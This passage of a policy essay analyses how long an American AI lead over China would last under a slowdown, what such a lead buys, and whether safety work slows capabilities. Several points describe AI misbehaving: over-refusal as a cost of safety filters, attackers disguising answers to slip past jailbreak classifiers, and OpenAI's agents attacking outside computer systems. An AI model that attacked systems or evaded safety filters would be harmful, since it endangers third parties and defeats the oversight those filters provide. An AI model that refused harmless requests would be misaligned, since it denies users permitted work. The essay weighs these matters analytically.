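This formula extends the earlier catch-up formula to a partial slowdown, with *k* in place of *f*. If the leader is seven months ahead and slows to half speed, its lead lasts 14 months when the follower is independent (*k* = 0) and 28 months when half of the follower's speed depends on the leader (*k* = 0.5). Other combinations give the following results, in months.

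| Leader's speed | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters (*v* = 0.75) | 28 | 37 | 56 | 112 |
| Half (*v* = 0.5) | 14 | 19 | 28 | 56 |
| Full pause (*v* = 0) | 7 | 9 | 14 | 28 |

Nobody has measured *k*. IFP estimated that distillation has closed half of an expected 13-month gap, which is a different quantity. Losing distillation might set Chinese developers back by 6.5 months once, after which they might progress as fast as before. In that case, *k* would be close to zero even if IFP's estimate is correct.

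*k* is also unlikely to stay constant. A follower seven months behind still has more to learn from the models the leader has already released. If the leader stopped tomorrow, the follower could keep studying those models for some time and might hardly slow down at first. It would slow more later, as it ran out of things to copy. A short pause may therefore shrink the leader's lead nearly as much as it would against an independent rival.

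The formula also shows a problem with the plan to get further ahead before slowing down. The people who proposed this plan to Qian in Washington wanted to do this by blocking distillation and tightening export controls. Suppose that a complete block increases the lead from 7 to 13.5 months, as IFP's estimate implies, but that Chinese developers then no longer depend on American models at all. If American developers slowed to half speed, the new lead would last 27 months with *k* = 0, compared with 28 months for the old lead with *k* = 0.5. The United States would be further ahead for most of that time, which has some value, but it would gain no extra time for caution.

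### Slower development or later release

ChinaTalk compares delaying releases with slowing development by limiting compute or the use of AI in AI research, and concludes that the American lead would probably survive such limits. Limits on compute shrink the lead less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. At IFP's exchange rate, each doubling of compute corresponds to about 3.25 months of lead. American laboratories that gave up half of their compute would lose that much once, provided that their remaining compute kept growing as fast as before. Under a freeze, they would lose another 3.25 months every time Chinese developers doubled their compute. Any limit that kept American compute growing more slowly than Chinese compute would also keep shrinking the lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore plausible for a fixed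 cut or a temporary limit, but under an indefinite freeze the lead would eventually run out unless Chinese progress stopped too.

A release delay cuts off the follower's access to the leader's new models without slowing the leader's own work. ChinaTalk therefore expects the gap between the best models in each side's labs to stay about the same or even grow. Anthropic's experience supports this, since all the campaigns it described targeted generally available models, and it saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not open to the public.

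Delaying a model's release works only against the channels that need access to the model. Employees still change jobs during the delay, and data sellers still offer older material at a discount. A thief would also have longer to steal the finished model before its release. Chinese developers could still learn from existing public models for a while, so the gap between the two sides' public products would probably shrink in the first months. Judging by the reaction to Kimi K3 in July, many people would take this as proof that China had caught up.

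The companies would lose sales by delaying. According to ChinaTalk, those sales would not necessarily go to Chinese developers. But if only one company delayed, they could go to its American rivals, which would keep releasing models, and Chinese developers would copy those models instead. As with a development slowdown, the leading companies could delay together at modest cost, but delaying alone would be expensive and mostly ineffective.

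### Could the follower manage without the leader?

Followers often copy because it is convenient. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that shortages of chips and good training data led some Chinese laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". If they had no new models to copy, they could put that effort into original work. They would lose some speed while they adjusted, and perhaps for longer, but less than their current reliance on copying suggests.

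Some Chinese companies already plan to rely less on copying. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was fear of the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported another, that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. China has plenty of people who could do original work. More than half of leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by the Hindustan Times' count of papers at the field's main conference, though many work outside China. DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of each chip have influenced developers everywhere. AI Under Heaven points out that most of these innovations have gone into products that imitate American ones. But that reflects what Chinese companies have chosen to work on, and they might choose differently if there were less to imitate.

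Zhang's worry about getting ahead points to a limit of the formula, which applies only until the follower draws level. After that, the follower has nothing left to copy. In the example above, it would lose the whole share *k* and continue at 1 − *k*, so it would overtake only if 1 − *k* were greater than *v*. With *k* = 0.5 and the leader at half speed, the two would stay level. This is bad news for anyone who wants to keep a lead, but it is less alarming than the usual picture of a Chinese project racing far ahead. If the leader has stopped completely, however, even a slow follower will pass it.

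Automated research could end the follower's dependence on the leader before the follower catches up. A follower needs only one model good enough at research to keep improving its successors. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers secure gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as this threshold approaches. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Once a follower has a model that good at research, a slowdown by the leader would take away much less of what it needs.

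Compute would still limit how many copies of the automated researcher each side could run, and the United States has the advantage in compute. A US slowdown that restricted automated research would give up part of that advantage unless China did the same. China might then gain more than a month on the United States for every month of pause, which would make *k* negative in the formula. It is therefore most reasonable to assume that China would slow down along with the United States if the slowdown begins while people still do most of the research.

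## What does a lead buy?

A country or company gains from being ahead only if it can turn its lead into something else, such as weapons, faster research, sales or influence over the rules. Some of these gains require having a better model than anyone else, even if only for a few months. Others require chips to run models on, or people and organisations that know how to use them. A development slowdown mainly affects the first kind of gain, because the leader gives up months of model lead but keeps its chips, and its users keep the models they already have.

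### Military power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most extreme version of the case for a lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as superiority, in technology and other areas, great enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The holder could then choose whether to create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

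In Bostrom's account, whether a small lead could become decisive depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days, a project a few months ahead will finish it before its nearest rival starts. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy and spy, and several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. So whether seven months is a long lead depends on how fast the transition will be.

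In his 2024 essays, Aschenbrenner argued that automated AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, rapidly taking AI from human level to far beyond it. He expected wider technological progress to follow, with as much advance in less than a decade as in the whole twentieth century. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, and it destroyed a large army with few losses of its own. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might even undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance if better sensors could find submarines.

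A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary military progress. That makes the comparison with Iraq reasonable. But today's American lead of seven months would equal only about six years, and armed forces often fight with equipment older than that. The calculation also assumes that factories, field tests and military training speed up as much as research does. So today's lead would probably not be decisive through better weapons alone. But if the jump in AI itself takes about a year, the leader could have AI well beyond human ability while a follower seven months behind is only reaching human level. On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, even today's lead might therefore be decisive if the leader could put that AI to use, for instance in cyberattacks, before the follower caught up.

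Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more moderate case. It rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic transition. It treats capability as the most important.

The paper sets out two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres and blocks distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company makes a large advance in 2028, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for something similar. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, the balance of power shifts in its favour, and democracies have no security advantage even though they developed the technology first.

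The gap in the second scenario is about the size of today's. If Anthropic is right, a lead of a few months offers little security when the follower adopts quickly, and the United States would lose less by using up its current lead than the paper's general warnings imply. Losing the chance to build a lead of a year or two would matter more. That would be a serious loss if such a lead is achievable, but building one depends on export controls and enforcement that don't yet exist.

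A lead of months matters most in computer security, because a government or company can use a new model as soon as it has one. Anthropic says Firefox's developers, who had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have searched American systems for the same kinds of flaws before anyone fixed them. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones, which gives defenders roughly that long to prepare.

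This is a real benefit of being a few months ahead, and seven months is long enough to matter. But the leader gets it only if defenders have the model before attackers do. A company that released such a model to everyone on the first day would lose much of the benefit. The benefit also depends on adoption, because the hospitals, power stations and offices that run the software have to install the repairs.

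### Research that speeds itself up

A lead could become more valuable if AI models speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose the leader's models double the speed of its research, and the follower gets the same speedup when it reaches the same point seven months later. The follower is still seven months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in seven months as it used to make in 14, so the gap in capability between their best models widens.

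The gap also grows in months only if the leader gains more from automated research than the follower does. Suppose the follower has fewer chips to run its AI researchers on, so it works at only 1.5 times the ordinary speed. After a year at double speed, the leader has made 24 months of ordinary progress. The follower needs 16 months to make the same progress and started seven months late, so it reaches that point 11 months after the leader.

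Anthropic argues that a company with more compute can run more experiments and so discover more efficient methods, and that this effect grows as models do more of the research. On this argument, the leader's extra compute widens the gap. A follower with as many chips as the leader would stay seven months behind, and one with more chips could overtake it.

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and to about 15 employees for interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results. The main finding, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch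 Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure of 1.9 measures how fast the scores are rising, whatever the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with high uncertainty. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI use alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

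METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in general. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But Infobae notes that the estimate may be too low if Anthropic automates more research tasks.

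Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and even if each employee finishes some tasks 12 times as fast, the company doesn't move 12 times as fast, because someone still has to wait for the experiments and decide what to do with the results.

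Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic soon published its own estimate of 1.88 times, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, as Zvi reports in a review of Claude Mythos 5.2. The two estimates agree closely, but both rely on Anthropic's index and data, so the second adds little independent support.

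The company's official position also changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research in July. METR said the public version of that risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold for AI research in its safety policy. Zvi notes that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

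Research can become twice as fast without the speedup becoming self-sustaining. If better models speed up research by 10%, and the resulting improvements add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total speedup approaches 20% but never exceeds it. The feedback becomes self-sustaining only when each round adds at least as much as the round before. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI research had not reached this point.

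METR's later findings fit with that. Bot Mutiny reports that METR judged AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. As long as people do those parts, each improvement can add only so much to the next. But METR's researchers saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though they were not confident, having changed their minds several times as they learned more. So the claim that AI research is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable for 2026 but a weak basis for plans that run to 2028.

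Even a confirmed doubling at Anthropic wouldn't show that the American lead is growing, because that depends on how much AI speeds up Chinese research, for which no comparable estimate exists. Unreleased models do favour the leader, because competitors cannot distil a model that only the developer's staff can use. The measured acceleration is clearest when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models, of which The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October. The stakes are smaller among American companies for now, because three weeks at double speed equal only six weeks at the old speed.

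### The race to the top

Amodei has a different reason for wanting Anthropic to be near the front. He calls it the "Race to the Top", by which he means that a company can show that responsible practices are workable and then use competition to spread them. Other developers can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its reports on risk can help the public and governments oversee the industry. He stresses that he does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

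Much of the pressure comes through hiring. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Zvi likes this mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which gives other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

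None of this requires a lead of several months. A company needs good researchers who want to work there, and methods that others find useful. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore slow down enough to fall to second place and keep some of its influence. How much is hard to judge, and a company that fell two years behind would probably have little left. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and Anthropic would do less of that from second place.

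Amodei's theory has had one recent test. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI then made the same promise, and an accord between the White House and leading AI companies recommended similar steps. The theory predicts this sequence, but the promises came soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, so OpenAI had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny. Zvi also finds that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

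The leader has the most valuable secrets, so being in the lead can make a company less open. McCandlish's defence of the redactions in METR's report is an example. If Anthropic had been a year behind, competitors would have learned much less from its methods. The company would have had less influence, but it could have shown outsiders more of the evidence they use to judge the danger.

Anthropic makes a similar claim about countries. It argues that safety talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States is far ahead, and that a close race makes both sides reluctant to adopt safety rules. The second point is plausible, but the first is doubtful because a country that is far behind may see any limit as an attempt to keep it there. The *Global Times* saw Amodei's September proposal that way when China was only some months behind.

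### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains a lasting economic advantage by widely spreading general-purpose technologies (those that many industries can use, such as electricity and computers). He disputes the idea that the country that invents a technology first gains the most power from it. He also argues that spreading these technologies depends more on training many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

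Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, then the most advanced science-based industry. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many branches of American manufacturing. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It didn't, because the United States was better at using computers across its economy and had more people with the skills to do so. Ding makes a similar argument about the first industrial revolution, when Britain had many skilled mechanics and other countries had scientists at least as good as Britain's.

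If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead hardly matters. General-purpose technologies have often taken decades to spread, and a country that gets a better model half a year later can easily make up the difference by training more people to use it. Ding has also argued that observers overestimate China's technological power because they judge it by its best laboratories and overlook how slowly new technology spreads through the rest of its economy.

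Three cases is a small sample, and each country differed from its rivals in many other ways. AI may also spread differently. A factory that switched from steam to electricity had to buy new machines and often change its layout, whereas a company can start using a new AI model over the internet the day it is released. Aschenbrenner expected models to become "drop-in remote workers", which an employer could use with little reorganisation. If he is right, AI will do some of the work needed to adopt it, and the shortage of skilled people that slowed earlier technologies will matter less.

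An even greater difference is that AI might automate the research that improves it. Machine tools and computers could not take over the work of inventing better ones. If AI can, the inventor's advantage might grow while others are still learning to use the first version. Ding's history applies best while people do most of the research, and is a poor guide if AI's improvement of AI becomes self-sustaining.

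Anthropic ranks capability first but accepts much of Ding's point. It warns that China could make up for its weaker models by integrating them faster into its economy and security services, and by selling cheap AI abroad. In its second scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run many data centres in poorer countries, using second-tier models that are good enough for most customers. Anthropic also says that large firms still prefer closed frontier models to Chinese open ones. A better model therefore helps to win customers who will pay for the best, but price and availability matter more to other customers.

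Adoption also takes compute, because each user request needs computing time. A country with few chips cannot run even an excellent model for everyone who wants it. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. American companies could slow the training of new models and still serve far more users than their Chinese competitors.

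If power comes from adoption, slowing development does little harm for some time, because businesses and governments have years of work to do with existing models. Delaying release keeps new models from followers who would copy them, but also from domestic users, so a country that cares most about adoption has reason to prefer slower development over delayed release. In computer security, giving a new model to selected defenders first avoids part of this problem.

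### Theft and sabotage

A lead is useful only if its owner can keep it. The easiest part to steal in one go is the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security and 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a software flaw.

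RAND's first security level should stop amateurs. The fifth should stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, which could spend years on it and use methods unknown to the public. China is one of the few states that could mount such an operation. RAND judged that AI companies could not reach the fifth level at the time, and would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

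If China stole an American model, it would erase the months-long lead in models but not the lead in compute. It would still have too few chips to run the model as widely as its American owner, or to train as many successors. It would also lack some of the practical knowledge of the owner's staff, though the model might help to replace it. The danger from theft is therefore greatest for uses that need only a few copies of the model, such as a cyberattack, and smaller for uses that need enough copies to serve a whole economy.

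Good security also slows a company's researchers, because it means isolating the most important computers and restricting who can use them. But if a rival would otherwise obtain the model, a slower, better-protected developer could keep more of its lead than a faster one. This is an exception to the usual trade-off between caution and staying ahead, at least where foreign governments are concerned.

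Sabotage also limits the value of a lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country which seemed close to dominating the others with AI would provoke an attack. Its rivals would expect that if they waited, the leader would either control a superintelligence and be able to dictate to them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

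The argument applies most strongly to the kind of lead Bostrom described. No government is likely to risk a war to close a seven-month gap in ordinary commercial models, but it might risk one to prevent a rival from gaining permanent control over it. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a country cannot simply race to a decisive advantage and enjoy it, because the attempt becomes more dangerous as it nears success.

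However, sabotage works only if the rival notices in time. Nuclear deterrence relies on missiles whose effects everyone understands, but governments disagree about which AI capability would be decisive and might not recognise it in a competitor's laboratory. If research sped up quickly inside a few data centres, rivals would have little time to act. The leader could also spread its work over many sites and might treat an attack on any of them as an act of war. These problems make sabotage an unreliable way to keep the peace, but a decisive lead is still unsafe to pursue, because a government that cannot tell how close its rival is may attack too early.

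## Does safety work delay capabilities or speed them up?

Protecting a model against theft slows down the people who work on it. The fourth premise of the overtaking argument is that safety work in general has the same effect, so a careful developer falls behind a careless one. Some safety measures may well slow development a great deal. Others now slow it so little that a rival would gain almost nothing by skipping them, and at least one, training on human feedback, helped turn language models into products people wanted.

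### Four kinds of cost

Some safety measures cost the company money each time someone uses the model. For instance, a second program that checks each answer for dangerous content takes extra computing time. A measure can also make the model get more problems wrong or refuse harmless requests. It can divert staff and compute from building the next model, or cause a delay while the company waits for a test or a repair.

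A delay is the only burden of safety work that can be measured directly in months. The others slow a developer down only if they take money, chips or working time that it would otherwise have used for the next model.

Diverted staff time is the hardest to measure, and the best figures cover only testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype filter for dangerous information. The testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, more than two years of full-time work for one person. But they were outsiders working for prizes of up to $15,000, so the testing took little of Anthropic researchers' time. The paper's list of about 40 authors is a better sign of the effort inside the company, although it doesn't show how long each of them worked on the project.

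OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the clearest example of safety work delaying capabilities. But the pauses followed accidents, so they are also evidence that a lack of caution can cause delays.

### What safety training does to reasoning

The idea that safety weakens a model is older than today's reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the term "alignment tax" to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) has a more useful definition. If *J* is a model's score on reasoning tests, the tax is

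*J*(before safety training) − *J*(after safety training),

and it is zero if the score stays the same or rises.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a model with 32 billion parameters. Another team had already trained the model to reason at length, which made it much better at mathematics and science but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals, which followed long reasoning in one version and a short, fixed thought in the other.

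| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on long-reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The longer refusals halved the harmful answers and erased about a third of the gains from that training.

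The size of the tax varied a lot between models. On a science test, a second model lost only one point after training on the long-reasoned refusals, while a third lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Some of the differences may be noise. One of the three tests behind the averages in the table, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and the first model solved three fewer of them after training on the long-reasoned refusals.

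Huang and colleagues suspect that the second model lost little performance because the refusals came from a related model and so resembled what it would have written. Other researchers have tried to reduce the loss by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or by using shorter reasoning in the safety examples. *SAVeR²* proposes training on moderately difficult examples and rewarding the model for answers that pass several automatic checks. The 2025 survey found that earlier remedies had reduced the loss but left "a slight drawback".

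The experiment is a poor guide to how much reasoning ability a frontier developer's model would lose through safety training. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and included nothing to preserve the model's reasoning. DeepSeek says it trained its R1 model for harmlessness and reasoning in the same stage, which should preserve more of that ability. The measure of harm was also crude. The paper's example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word, and refusing to provide one hardly makes a model safer in ways that matter to this debate.

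Reasoning and safety also don't always conflict. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared how well 32 models resisted attempts to get harmful answers out of them, and the three safest were all reasoning models. So safety training does reduce capabilities, but much of the loss seems to come from doing it carelessly.

### A filter that became much cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best example of a safety measure's running cost, because the company measured it in two successive versions. They are filters against jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get information a model would normally refuse to give. They cover a few subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons. To build them, Anthropic wrote a list of rules (the "constitution") about what the model may and may not discuss, had a model generate thousands of allowed and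 forbidden examples from those rules, and trained smaller models to tell the two apart.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to screen the user's request and another to screen the answer as the model wrote it. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more compute. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations that Sharma and colleagues tested. Their earlier prototype had refused far more requests.

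*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had learned to disguise an answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. The team therefore had one classifier read both sides of the conversation, which made the system more robust but required 50% more computation. To reduce this, they added a first check that screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to the full classifier. The first check reuses calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

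The newer system needs 3.5% as much extra compute as the earlier one. The earlier system added 23.7%, so the newer one adds about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is an increase over an unfiltered model, while the 0.05% is the share of all requests that the new filter blocked. When Cunningham and colleagues compared both systems directly, the old one refused 0.073% of requests and the new one 0.050%, a drop of about a third. They also found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts to break the new system, compared with about four expected at the old system's rate. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the new filter, which uses less computing power, is also stronger. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

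Suppose a company uses half its compute to serve customers and half for research, and has to take the filter's compute out of research. The first version of the filter would then cut its research compute by 23.7%. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute, that would mean a one-time delay of about five and a half weeks. The second version would delay the company by less than two days. Since the leading American companies are often only weeks apart, a company could have lost its lead by using the first version, but not the second.

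However, these filters deal with users who ask for dangerous information and do little about a model that pursues its own goals. Nobody knows how much time or compute it will take to keep control of models much more capable than today's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a limit on the risk each company may take, and argues that it would give companies a reason to agree on AI algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. If that means ten times as much compute for the same result, the delay at the rate above is about 11 months, which is longer than the average American lead over China of seven months. No company would accept such a delay alone, and even the United States could hardly accept it without an agreement with China or a larger lead.

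### When safety training made the product better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as research on how to make AI do what people want. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model rates highly.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that came out of safety research, to train language models to follow instructions. Human raters preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method thus did more for users than making the model over 100 times as large.

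The tax, as defined above, was still above zero on some tests. The 2025 survey cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. But customers cared more about whether the model followed their instructions.

How much customers value safety today is less clear. They don't want every kind of caution, since false refusals annoy them. But an unreliable model is hard to sell, and OpenAI earned nothing from the one whose release it cancelled in September 2026. Still, customers don't seem to pay for all safety work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He gives no figures, and the claim flatters his company, but it suggests that the market alone would have supported less caution.

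### Does alignment research speed up the race?

Safety research that makes AI more useful may also bring dangerous AI closer. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended his work against this charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023. He argued that researchers have to put simple solutions into practice before they can make progress on harder problems. Two more ambitious ideas build directly on RLHF methods: having AI systems debate each other, and having them help people judge work that is too difficult to check alone.

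He also thought the harm was small, because safety researchers were a small part of the field, others would have developed RLHF sooner or later, and training a model to imitate good answers worked almost as well. He guessed that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought holding RLHF back could even have been harmful, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

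The replies concentrated on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. One commenter argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and had made it much easier to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have noticed anyway, probably with GPT-4.

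Both sides had some evidence. OpenAI had recently released two versions of GPT-3, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. Christiano thought the second was only modestly better, though other commenters warned that the two might differ in other ways. The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which was so aggressive towards users that the critic called it "economically unviable". This would suggest that RLHF was very valuable if Microsoft had trained Sydney without it, but that was an outsider's guess.

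The two sides' estimates were closer than they first appeared. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion in investment to a total of $200 to $500 billion, or 2 to 5%. He estimated that this would bring human-level AI one to two weeks closer, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would speed up human-level AI three to five times as much as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly to building such systems. That would bring human-level AI three to ten weeks closer, using Christiano's conversion from money to time. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

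Another commenter argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they had done harm by speeding up AI. The reply was that it matters when and how people do something, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but it leaves open how large the benefits were. Speeding up AI by a few weeks was worth it if RLHF made further safety research possible, but not if it mainly made models pleasant to talk to.

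Whether safety work delays or speeds up capabilities is a question about the whole field's pace, while the overtaking argument is about who is ahead. Any serious competitor could adopt RLHF, and its profitability gave them all a reason to. Methods like this don't put a careful company at a disadvantage, but they can still speed up the field and leave everyone with less time to prepare.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

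When the same work makes a model both safer and more useful, it is hard to tell which a company has improved. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen general tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so it works as a single score for general capability.

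Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and one near zero means capability is a poor predictor of safety. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

MT-Bench, a test of how well models handle conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. The general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so MT-Bench, which many people used to measure alignment, tracked capability more closely than one capability test usually tracks another. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, so a company could raise its "alignment" scores just by training a larger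 model.

Ren and colleagues conclude that tests like these can't show progress on safety as such. At least for these two tests, that reading is better than the optimistic one, that safety improves automatically with capability and nobody has to slow down for it. People prefer clever answers, and a preference for an answer does not show whether the model would deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon. They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, and that it is hard to guess in advance which safety tests will be independent of capability.

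Larger models may not automatically be more resistant to misuse. Huawei's later comparison covered models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and one of the three safest had only 20 billion.

This matters for the fourth premise because a company that raises its safety scores without holding back capabilities may not have become any safer. The way to find out how much caution holds back capabilities is to study measures that change something other than general capability. Anthropic's filters qualify because the company measured attacks on the filters themselves, but a high Chatbot Arena rating does not.

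### Who else benefits from safety research

A developer that publishes a safety method pays to develop it once, and its competitors can then use it for free. This safety spillover protects people from accidents at other companies and reduces what those companies save by skipping safeguards. When the only known filter needed 23.7% more compute, a competitor could save a significant amount of money by going without it. Now that a published design needs only about 1% more, skipping it saves almost nothing. Research that lowers the safety tax therefore weakens the overtaking argument, even if competitors never become more responsible.

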